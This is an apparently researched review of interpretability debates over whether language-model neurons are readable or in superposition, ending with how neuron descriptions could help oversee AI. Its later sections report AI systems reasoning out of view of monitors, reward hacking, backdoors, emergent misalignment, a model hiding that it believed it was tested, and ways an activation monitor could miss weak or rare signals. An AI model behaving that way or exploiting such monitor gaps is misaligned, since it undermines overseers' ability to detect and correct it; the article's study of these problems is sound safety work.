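This is probably because random weights still produce consistently different activations for different tokens. When Heap and colleagues removed that consistency by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

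The SAEs did find different things in trained networks than in random ones. In later layers of trained networks, their units fired on a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they responded to more abstract properties. In random networks, the units fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs.

### What neurons miss

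Learned features have their clearest advantage over neurons in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. Transcoders did best, but neurons came close, with an average score of 0.988. This score is the probability that a unit is more active on a random example of the phrase than on a random example of something else.

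Such a score can overstate how well a unit detects a rare phrase. If the phrase occurs ten times in a million tokens, each occurrence still ranks below about 12,000 other tokens on average. The researchers therefore checked what activated each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder unit's top example contained the phrase for 75.6% of phrases, compared with close to zero for neurons. A neuron may respond to a phrase along with many other things, but it hardly ever specialises in one phrase.

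They found a similar advantage in a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B had no dedicated neuron for red in the layer they studied, and instead activated three polysemantic ones. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into units that responded only to red. One neuron's activations looked mixed overall, but those that occurred when the transcoder unit was also active formed a separate cluster.

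The extra curve detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* are a similar case from an image model.

Learned features also outperform neurons at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily examples that activate a unit can be told apart from other examples. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the full range. This matters for any prompt where a neuron is only moderately active but still affects the answer.

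It's harder to show that the model itself uses these extra features. A transcoder unit can learn to detect a phrase because doing so helps it predict the layer's output, even if the layer treats the phrase as just one case of something broader. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents the phrases and the colour in this form. They still hold that the model uses some structure outside single neurons, and they call for better ways to trace it.

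One way to check would be to remove a phrase unit's contribution from the layer's output whenever the unit fires. If the model's predictions got worse after that phrase but not after similar ones, the unit would correspond to something the model relies on. The stable units that match no neuron would be good ones to test first.

Larger models may also have neurons for more specific things. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it has many more neurons per layer than a dense model that uses similar compute. Its neurons passed the stricter phrase test in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in dense models.

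### Treating directions as concepts

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, presented SAEs in 2024 as the natural method for anyone who accepts both superposition and the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions. Cammarata disputes superposition, but his approach still relies on the linear representation hypothesis whenever researchers read a neuron's output vector as a concept.

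Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that relying on this hypothesis is unsafe. Under the hypothesis, adding more of a direction should make its concept stronger, and adding two directions should combine their concepts. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

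A small example shows how strength can change a vector's meaning. Suppose later parts of a network compute two outputs from the strength s of one direction:

A = ReLU(ReLU(s − 1) − 2 × ReLU(s − 3)), B = ReLU(s − 3)

At a strength of 2, A is 1 and B is 0. At a strength of 5, the direction is the same, but A is 0 and B is 2.

Hewitt searched for vectors that would behave this way, so the experiments show that such directions exist but not that networks commonly use them. The directions of SAEs or neurons might behave much more simply. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider SAE directions more natural than ones found by direct optimisation. There is a stronger case for considering neuron directions natural, because the model itself writes neurons' output vectors. But it writes each vector only at certain strengths and together with many others, and its later layers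 may respond differently under other conditions.

For the "John" neuron in Llama, the words that its output vector promotes therefore suggest a hypothesis about its effect. Researchers could test this hypothesis by adding the vector at increasing strengths within the neuron's normal range and checking whether "John" becomes steadily more likely, and SAE features need the same test.

### Choosing a tool

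Neurons now seem a better starting point than sparse autoencoders or transcoders for tracing a computation through a model's middle and later layers. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and many of the units a transcoder would find in those layers resemble neurons. Neurons are also convenient for studying how a model changes during training, since researchers would otherwise have to train or adapt a sparse autoencoder or transcoder for each saved copy of the model.

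The case for neurons is strongest in mixture-of-experts models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many units as the layer has neurons. A layer with many experts would need an enormous transcoder, so in practice they recommend not using one. But their main measurements come from dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they think mixture-of-experts models may contain interesting cases of superposition.

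A large transcoder makes more sense for studying early layers, specific phrases and neurons that seem mixed. Researchers can use it to divide up a neuron's activations, as in the case of red, without treating the transcoder's units as a replacement for the layer. Training it twice would help remove units that depend on the random initialization, but would take twice the compute.

Neither neurons nor learned features are the obvious choice when the task is only to detect something and labelled examples are available. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression matched SAEs, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Neurons and learned features are more useful when there are no labels yet, or when researchers want to know how the model arrives at an answer.

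When a model spreads a concept thinly over hundreds of neurons, the concept would be hard to read from individual neurons, and a transcoder might find a different combination each time researchers train it. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't offer a method for such cases, and nobody knows how common they are.

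## Neel Nanda's objection and other criticism

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

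MIT Technology Review also reported two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In his view, the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. In late November the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors took the middle position that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons.

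The essay's argument has four steps, and these critics object to different ones:

| Step | Cammarata's main support | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The founding examples were misread | Better pictures of the old neurons, and a retrained image model | The critics' reported comments don't address it |
| Most neurons have one main job | About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B | Nanda: this stretches "readable" |
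| So MLP neurons are not in superposition | Things that share a neuron are mostly related | Linsefors agrees, but thinks the residual stream is in superposition |
| So researchers can understand networks directly | He feels he mostly understands the retrained image model | Hilton: almost everything remains unexplained. Potts: the problems are no easier |

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features even in that old image model that don't appear in single neurons, which gives some reason to doubt the founding examples. But the weakest step in the argument is probably the inference from "most neurons have one job" to "no superposition".

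### From one job to no superposition

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity and superposition are separate claims, so an audit of single neurons can't show by itself whether a network uses superposition.

Counting by poles makes this clear. Suppose every pole in a layer of Qwen3-32B represented exactly one feature, and the two features on each neuron were unrelated. An auditor would give the layer a perfect score. Yet it would represent 51,200 features with 25,600 neurons, which is superposition by the formal test of Elhage and colleagues. Their toy models also produced such pairs of opposites.

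This kind of superposition is fairly harmless, because a later layer can separate the two features by their sign. The only drawback is that they cancel when both are present. So Cammarata can be right that he can read the neurons even when a critic is right that superposition is real.

The poles that nobody understands yet could also hold more than their share of features. If they make up 3% of the layer, there are 1,536 of them. If each takes part in 20 features, and each feature uses five of them, they would hold 6,144 features. If each of the remaining poles held one feature, 3% of the poles would account for 11% of the features.

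Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on what researchers count as one thing. He argues against superposition on the grounds that things that share a neuron are usually related. That is a claim about meaning, so a formal count of features doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, he can't use the 90% figure alone to rule out superposition.

### Nanda's standard

*Media Monitor* doesn't give Nanda's reasons, but his team's strategy suggests one. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now tries to solve problems that suit its skills and directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and it measures progress with empirical feedback.

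By that standard, a discovery about neurons is a big update only if it helps with such a problem. Suppose two teams have to find out why a model gave a strange answer, and only one has descriptions of the model's neurons. If both teams find the cause equally often and equally fast, the descriptions made no practical difference, even if they are all accurate. Nanda applied much the same standard to sparse autoencoders in 2024.

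Cammarata, by contrast, wants what he calls "rapid normal science", in which large numbers of AI agents test explanations of a network's own neurons and circuits. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether those parts make sense, and practical uses can come later. He and Nanda could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about how important the result is.

The complaint about the word "readable" is more factual. Cammarata counts a pole as having one main job even if it has small related offshoots. A stricter reader might want a description that also predicts the offshoots before calling the neuron readable. Researchers could score one random set of neurons by both standards. If 90% passed the looser standard and 85% passed the stricter one, the dispute would be mostly about wording, but if only 40% passed the stricter one, Nanda's complaint would be serious.

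Cammarata acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also said that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models. They published these on 10 November, three weeks after the article, so Nanda's reported verdict applies to the essay and not to those results.

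Cammarata's concession about combinations is an important one, because much of the evidence for superposition in language models concerns combinations of neurons.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on image models

Nanda helped to produce some of that evidence as an independent researcher. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, asked how many neurons someone has to look at to tell whether a feature is present in a text. They used simple classifiers called sparse probes, which work like this:

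1. Choose a feature, such as whether the text is in French, and collect examples with and without it.
2. Record the activations of all the neurons in a layer.
3. Choose a small number of neurons, k, and train a linear classifier that sees only those.
4. Repeat with different values of k and compare the accuracy.

If the best single neuron predicts a feature as well as a large group does, the layer may have a neuron dedicated to that feature. If accuracy keeps rising as more neurons are included, the information is spread across them. The researchers tested more than 100 features in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context. In the early layers, the models represented many features through small combinations of neurons, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

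A combination of neurons can reliably detect a two-word phrase such as "social security" even when each neuron responds mostly to other things. Suppose the phrase makes up one in 100,000 tokens, and five neurons respond to it. Each of them also responds to 1% of all other tokens, so only about one in 1,000 of its activations comes from the phrase. But if the neurons' other responses are independent, all five are active on an unrelated token only once in ten billion. A later neuron that activates only when all five do would almost never make a mistake.

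A successful probe doesn't prove superposition, though. One neuron might respond to any word that follows "social", and another to the word "security". Both would be easy to read, and a probe that combined them would detect the phrase "social security". Cammarata calls this ordinary composition. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking what else activates the neurons. The other triggers should be phrases like "social worker" and "security guard" if this is composition, but unrelated to one another if it is superposition.

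Shone and Dunlap list the 2023 study among those that found neurons responding to many unrelated inputs, which supports superposition. They propose looking at a neuron's output instead. This works well for the "John" neuron near the end of Llama, but it's harder in early layers, where a neuron's output passes through many more steps before it affects a word. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoders also found that neurons in dense models rarely specialise in one phrase.

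The newer work addresses only part of the 2023 study. It confirms and extends what Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found in the middle layers, which was neurons with clear roles, but it has done much less to explain the early layers.

More recent evidence concerns interference, the faint signals that overlapping features cause in each other. A network that computes with such features has to remove these signals, or they will spoil later steps. Earlier theoretical work showed that removing them requires a kind of error correction that treats the directions of real features differently from other directions.

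A simple threshold shows the effect. Suppose a neuron detects a feature by taking a dot product z and computing ReLU(z − 0.3). When the feature is inactive, z is near zero, so the neuron outputs zero despite small amounts of noise. Moving the activation vector 0.5 along the feature's direction raises z to 0.5 and the output to 0.2. Moving it the same distance in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically changes z by only about 0.008, so the output stays at zero.

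Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this in real language models. They disturbed activations in the residual stream and found that the models were robust to small disturbances. They describe their work as the first empirical test of the prediction and present the results as evidence for it.

This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an old picture, and Cammarata's audit doesn't address it. But it isn't evidence against readable neurons either. The neuron in the example has a single function and a threshold, and it produces exactly the pattern the theory predicts. It would produce the same pattern if all the features were perpendicular, as long as there was some other noise worth removing. The test is better evidence of how a network protects its signals than of whether a person can understand its neurons.

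### Superposition in one place and not the other

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the two sides' claims apply to different parts of the model. She expects to find superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons. Her claim covers only well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

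One of her four reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference, a problem she has studied in toy models. Suppose a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions holds 40,000 possible features in roughly random directions, and 100 of them are active at full strength. When the next layer reads any one feature, the other active features add noise of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If the layer detects a feature whenever its reading is above 0.5, it will wrongly detect about 27 features.

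If the MLP neurons are in superposition too and add the same amount of independent noise, total noise rises only from 0.16 to 0.22, but the number of false detections rises from about 27 to about 470, nearly five times the number of features actually present. A moderate amount of noise can therefore be tolerable in one place but ruinous when a second place adds the same amount.

The numbers depend on the assumptions. With only ten active features, the same calculation gives almost no false detections in either case. Training can also arrange directions so that features that often occur together don't interfere. So the argument shows that superposition in both places can cause many false detections, but doesn't rule it out.

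Linsefors also points out that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times the number of dimensions in the stream. All 32 layers write to the same stream, so there are 112 neurons for each dimension. If something has to overlap, it makes sense for it to overlap there.

Her third reason is that error correction probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Neurons that clean up noise can't do other work, so correction could use up the capacity a network gained from superposition. This doesn't conflict with the results of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, because they disturbed the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition anyway. Correction could be worthwhile there even if it isn't among the neurons.

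The fourth reason comes from VPD, a method Goodfire developed to break a model's weights into simple parts. Each part should do only a small piece of what the model has learned, and any one input should need only a small fraction of the parts. Linsefors notes that VPD finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If these layers computed more functions than they have neurons, one would expect more parts than neurons.

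That's suggestive, but the count depends on how well the method finds rare functions. A part that matters for one token in ten million is easy to miss, and superposition works best for rare features. Even if there are fewer parts than neurons, each part may not belong to one neuron. Two parts could be spread across the same two neurons, as in the layer where one neuron responds to cats plus cars and another to cats minus cars. That layer would have no superposition, but neither neuron would be easy to read. Linsefors's position therefore supports Cammarata on superposition without showing that he is right about readability.

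Research on toy models gives her some further support. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* looks at a small network that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. It did better than it could have by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest, which made it look like a clear case of superposition. But the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs together in the outputs the network was trained to produce. The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. A network can therefore appear to use superposition when it is relying on something else.

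### More facts than neurons

An obvious objection to Linsefors is that language models contain far more facts than neurons. If each neuron can hold only one thing, the models seem to need superposition to store the rest. Linsefors thinks they can store them without it.

The objection treats a neuron as a slot for one fact, but a neuron has thousands of weights. Storing a fact that picks one answer from a million possibilities takes about 20 bits, so a million such facts take about 20 million bits. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 12,288 weights. If each weight stored one bit, about 1,600 neurons could hold the million facts, at roughly 600 facts per neuron.

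Researchers at Stanford have shown how to build such a store directly. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, write facts into an MLP with a formula instead of training it. The idea behind a Hebbian memory is to turn each question into a vector k and its answer into a vector v, and to add up their products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

If the k vectors have length 1, asking about the first fact gives

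Wk₁ = v₁ + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + v₃(k₃ · k₁) + …

The result is the right answer plus a little of every other answer, in proportion to how much its question overlaps with the one asked. A nonlinear function helps suppress the unwanted part. For example, squaring the overlaps leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks an overlap of 0.2 to 0.04. Garcia and colleagues report that their construction stores facts at the best rate information theory allows, up to a constant factor. The number of weights it needs grows in proportion to F log F for F facts. Earlier studies had found that trained language models come close to this rate.

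Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether a fact is a feature. A model that stores who wrote each of 10,000 books doesn't need a separate direction for each fact. It could have directions for books and for authorship, and combine them to get the answer. The facts would then share weights, but the layer wouldn't have to fit any extra features.

The construction gives less reason to think that neurons are readable. Garcia and colleagues understand how their MLPs store facts because they built them, and a neuron that contributes to hundreds of unrelated facts might not have a short description. Shone and Dunlap's results give Cammarata more support, since they found that the neurons behind a fact in a trained model generally represent related concepts.

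Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice. An example that Hewitt mentions shows why one might agree. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. If each day is a feature, fitting seven of them into a two-dimensional plane is superposition, and neighbouring days overlap by 0.62. But the ring is a single structure, and the overlaps are useful because they show which days are close together. Separating the days into seven independent features would lose that information.

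### Ninety per cent and 0.01%

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata estimates the share of poles with one main job, while Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's inner workings researchers understand. *Media Monitor* doesn't explain how Hilton arrived at his figure.

Both could easily be right. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers. In each pair, the earlier neuron can affect the later one. If researchers had a perfect description of every neuron and had worked out the purpose of 100 million of these connections, they would still have explained less than 0.01% of the connections.

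That way of counting is too harsh, because most of the connections probably do very little. But it shows that a list of neuron descriptions, though useful, is far from explaining what the network does.

The choice of models also matters, because Hilton wrote about top-tier models, while those Cammarata names, such as Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, are open models that outsiders can inspect. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on models with secret architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

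Hilton also complained about the impression the essay leaves. Some of the reactions were extravagant. MIT Technology Review reported that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. The essay also attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata labeled the essay a working hypothesis, but its title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more confident.

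In October, Potts's word "hunch" was a fair criticism of the language-model part of the essay's summary, which gave percentages for Qwen3-32B without the sample size or the method of judging. It's less fair now, because Tigges and colleagues have published tests that neurons could have failed, and Shone and Dunlap have found supporting evidence at another company. His second point, that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems easier, is harder to dismiss. Arora and colleagues found that even a fairly complete circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Readable neurons make each part of the circuit easier to interpret, but there are still many parts.

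### What other researchers had already shown

Another complaint is that the research group Transluce had shown much of this a year earlier. inneratom-ai calls Transluce's November 2025 work "foundational" and credits it with showing that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. The complaint has some merit because one of the essay's main practical recommendations is to trace circuits through a network's own neurons.

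Other parts of the case were even older. In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues reported apparently dedicated neurons in the middle layers of language models. The automated neuron descriptions that Shone and Dunlap used for Llama date from 2024.

But none of these results establishes Cammarata's claim. A circuit can be sparse and faithful even if its neurons are hard to read, and a few dedicated neurons don't show that most neurons have one main job. The rereading of the old image examples, the retrained image models and the estimate for Qwen3-32B go further than the earlier work, but they are the parts of the argument with the least published detail to support them.

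### Attention and the connections between neurons

Tigges and colleagues define neurons as the hidden units of MLP layers, which leaves out attention. In Qwen3-32B, each neuron has three vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the 1.6 million neurons account for about 25 billion weights, roughly three quarters of the model. Attention has about 6 billion more, and even a complete description of every neuron wouldn't explain what those attention weights do.

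Attention matters even for the neurons that researchers understand best. The "John" neuron in Llama is active at the point where the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so the neuron gets information about the earlier words "fourth" and "Gospel" only after attention has brought it forward. If the model named the wrong author because attention had picked up "second" from another sentence, a correct description of the neuron could still fail to reveal the mistake.

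Measuring the connections between neurons is a separate difficulty. Researchers use dot products to estimate how strongly one neuron affects a later one, but the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all the neurons' vectors perpendicular. Some neurons will therefore appear to be connected only because their vectors happen to overlap.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these accidental connections interference weights. They define them as interactions between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They assume that neurons are polysemantic and use learned features instead, but readable neurons would have the same problem because the stream is narrow.

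A neuron in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B has about 229,000 neurons in the layers before it. If their output vectors pointed in random directions, a typical overlap with one of the middle neuron's input vectors would be 1/64. About 15 of the earlier neurons would have an overlap more than four times that size by chance. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights could mistake these 15 for part of a circuit.

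One solution is to check which connections the model uses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such a connection has no effect when the model processes ordinary text, even if its weight is large. Turner and colleagues went further and trained a one-layer transformer so that they could measure how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's performance.

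Cammarata's team avoids part of this problem by tracing contributions on real text, where a connection counts only if the earlier neuron is active. But this explains only what the model did on the texts they tried. Two neurons that were never active together in those texts might both respond to an unusual prompt, and an accidental connection between them would then affect the answer.

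## What readable neurons would mean for overseeing AI

AI companies check their models largely by reading what the models write, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering. These checks work only if the important reasoning appears in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers who can't rely on the text have to look at the activations instead.

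If most neurons are readable, they could do so roughly as follows:

1. AI agents write and test a short description of every neuron.
2. An overseer searches the descriptions for anything worrying, such as nerve agents or hiding information from a user.
3. Software watches the neurons that turn up and raises an alarm when they become strongly active.
4. Researchers switch these neurons off, or add their output vectors, to check that they affect the model's behaviour.
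5. After further training, researchers compare each neuron with its earlier version to see what changed.

Much of the appeal of readable neurons is that nobody has to train a second model to find features. In 2024, Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, but said that finding all of them would take vastly more computing power than training Claude had. Nobody knows in advance how many features there are, whereas a model's neurons are all known from the start.

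Describing that whole list can be cheap. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a model of only 8 billion parameters to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and published the descriptions in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. On automated tests, these were about as good as a human expert's. But the cost depends on how thoroughly the agents investigate. At one cent per pole, describing all of Qwen3-32B would cost about $33,000. With a dollar's worth of experiments per pole, it would cost about $3.3 million, and much more for the largest models.

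Cammarata proposes running experiments on networks "at agentic scale" and thinks the outlook for the field may be much better than he had feared. He is talking about how well researchers can study networks, and using that knowledge to catch a dangerous model would take several more steps. The one non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands sorts photographs. It makes one calculation per image and has no opportunity to deceive anyone, so researchers can learn little from it about how hard it would be to find a hidden aim in a language model that works on a task for hours.

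### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

The most direct evidence on safety uses comes from the second part of Shone and Dunlap's study, which tested neurons in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens gave for its outputs. Neither method used labelled examples of the behaviour in question.

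Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has yet collected examples of a danger. Someone worried about a new kind of fraud could look for relevant neurons the same day, then train a classifier once they had enough cases.

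Harmful messages are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, about one alarm in 12 is correct. A neuron that is accurate enough to help a researcher search through transcripts could still be useless as an automatic alarm.

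Goodfire itself used trained detectors for a problem of this kind. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), published a month before Cammarata's essay, describes monitors for reward hacking, or gaming the score for a task instead of doing the task properly. The monitors are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Three of the five people who wrote the company's later paper on neurons also worked on these probes. The two lines of work are compatible, because a probe can draw on many neurons at once and its makers already knew which behaviour they wanted to catch.

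Shone and Dunlap tested steering by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and found that it worked about as well as adding vectors that had to be trained. This is a strong result for an untrained method, and it confirms that the output vectors can change what a model does. But the effect of adding a vector may differ from what the neuron normally does.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons in both directions and prompted the model with "Who are you?" About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. In one extreme example, pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 up produced a reply that described the model as a smallpox virus.

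An overseer might well want to look at that neuron, but the reply doesn't show that the neuron usually has anything to do with smallpox, let alone that the model is dangerous. The first push for every neuron was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual-stream vector at that layer, while in normal use a neuron's contribution is one of thousands. The *Neuron Persona Library* also notes that no human has checked its labels, which came from Claude Haiku, and that 44 of 580 clear personas did not reappear when its makers reran them in different batches.

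### Finding a behaviour that someone has hidden

Auditing is a harder test because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately given a flaw. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds:

- A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.
- In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
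- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem to have nothing to do with it.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour, and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. Examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour that the training had produced. Shone and Dunlap also concluded that finetuning, the additional training that produced the flaws, reuses functions that neurons already had.

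This reuse could reduce the work of oversight. If finetuning mostly changes when neurons' existing functions are used, rather than giving neurons entirely new ones, researchers would not have to describe the whole model again after every round of training. The old descriptions would remain useful, and an auditor could concentrate on the neurons that changed. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, if one neuron in a thousand changed noticeably, the auditor would have about 459 to examine.

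Working from the weights also helps auditors find backdoors. An auditor who only talks to the model has to guess the trigger, which could be any phrase. But the training that installed the backdoor must have changed some weights, and those changes are there whether or not anyone types the phrase. The auditor can look at which inputs the changed neurons now respond to more strongly and try those first.

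The comparison needs an earlier version of the model without the flaw. A company has one if the flaw arose in a short final round of training, but not if the model learned it gradually from the original training data. A long period of reinforcement learning may also change so many neurons that a list of them no longer narrows the search much. A flaw that researchers installed on purpose may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, because the deliberate training targeted a single behaviour.

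Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

Other researchers have made progress on audits by training additional models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

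During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. The descriptions cover the combined activity in the residual stream, which a reader given only a list of neurons would have to work out. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so they checked their findings with other methods.

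| Tool | What researchers have to prepare | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | A description of each neuron | What individual neurons detect and write, mainly when strongly active |
| Probe | Labelled examples and a small classifier | Whether one known behaviour or topic is present |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model | A written account of a whole activation vector |

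Neurons are the easiest of these tools to start with, and they connect directly to the weights. Researchers could test whether they are also the best tool for an audit by comparing how agents equipped with each tool do on the same misaligned models with the same budget.

### From descriptions to behaviour

An overseer with accurate descriptions of a model's features might still be unable to predict what the model will do. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when Claude read a scam email, and that presumably helped it recognise scams and warn people about them. When researchers activated the feature strongly enough, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. An overseer could have found the feature by searching for "scam", but could not have determined from the label alone whether Claude was using it to warn people about scams or to write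 them.

Aims are harder to find than knowledge for much the same reason. A neuron for deception could be active while a model reads a detective novel, checks a contract for fraud or lies to its user. To identify an aim, an overseer would have to know how the model uses such neurons when choosing what to do, and whether it makes the same kind of choice in different situations. Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is more relevant here than the share of readable neurons.

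The neurons that nobody can read yet are another problem, although Cammarata puts them at only about 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B. If 3% of poles are unread, scattered at random, and a dangerous behaviour involves 20 poles, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 is unread, but the rest would probably be enough to reveal the behaviour. The risk is greater if unread poles are concentrated in hidden behaviours. They may be, because such behaviours may depend on rarely active poles, for which agents have few examples to work from.

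Weak activations could also make a monitor less reliable. Suppose software raises an alarm when any neuron related to concealment reaches an activation of 5. Twenty such neurons at an activation of 1 would not trigger it. Yet if all the neurons' output vectors were similar in length and direction, the combined output of those twenty would be about four times as strong as that of one neuron at 5. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch this case but also flag many harmless passages. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues are also least precise for weak activations.

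Adding up twenty similar neurons is easy once someone thinks of it, but combinations of unlike neurons are much harder to check. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, which makes about 41 billion pairs. Each part of a harmful plan might look innocent, with some neurons representing a chemical, others a delivery address and others a way to phrase an order. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons but are still readable, which gives some hope. But they knew which fact they were looking for, and an overseer may not know which combination matters.

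### Inputs that nobody has tested

Researchers can describe neurons only from the texts they try, but a model in use will receive texts that nobody has tried. testingthewaters argues that this problem concerns the central purpose of interpretability. The post quotes an early statement of that purpose by Elhage and colleagues, who pointed out that people keep discovering new abilities and problems in large models years after training. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even anticipate those of future models.

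Descriptions of neurons add most when they let an overseer predict a problem on a new kind of input before it happens. Even a correct account of everything a model does on a billion ordinary web pages adds less, because the overseer could already have seen that behaviour by running the model on those pages. testingthewaters therefore wants to know what was in the prompts and documents that Goodfire used.

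A large collection of text can still miss a rare trigger phrase. A phrase that turns up once in a trillion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the size of the one that Tigges and colleagues used. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day would process the phrase about once a day, and an attacker who knew it could use it at any time.

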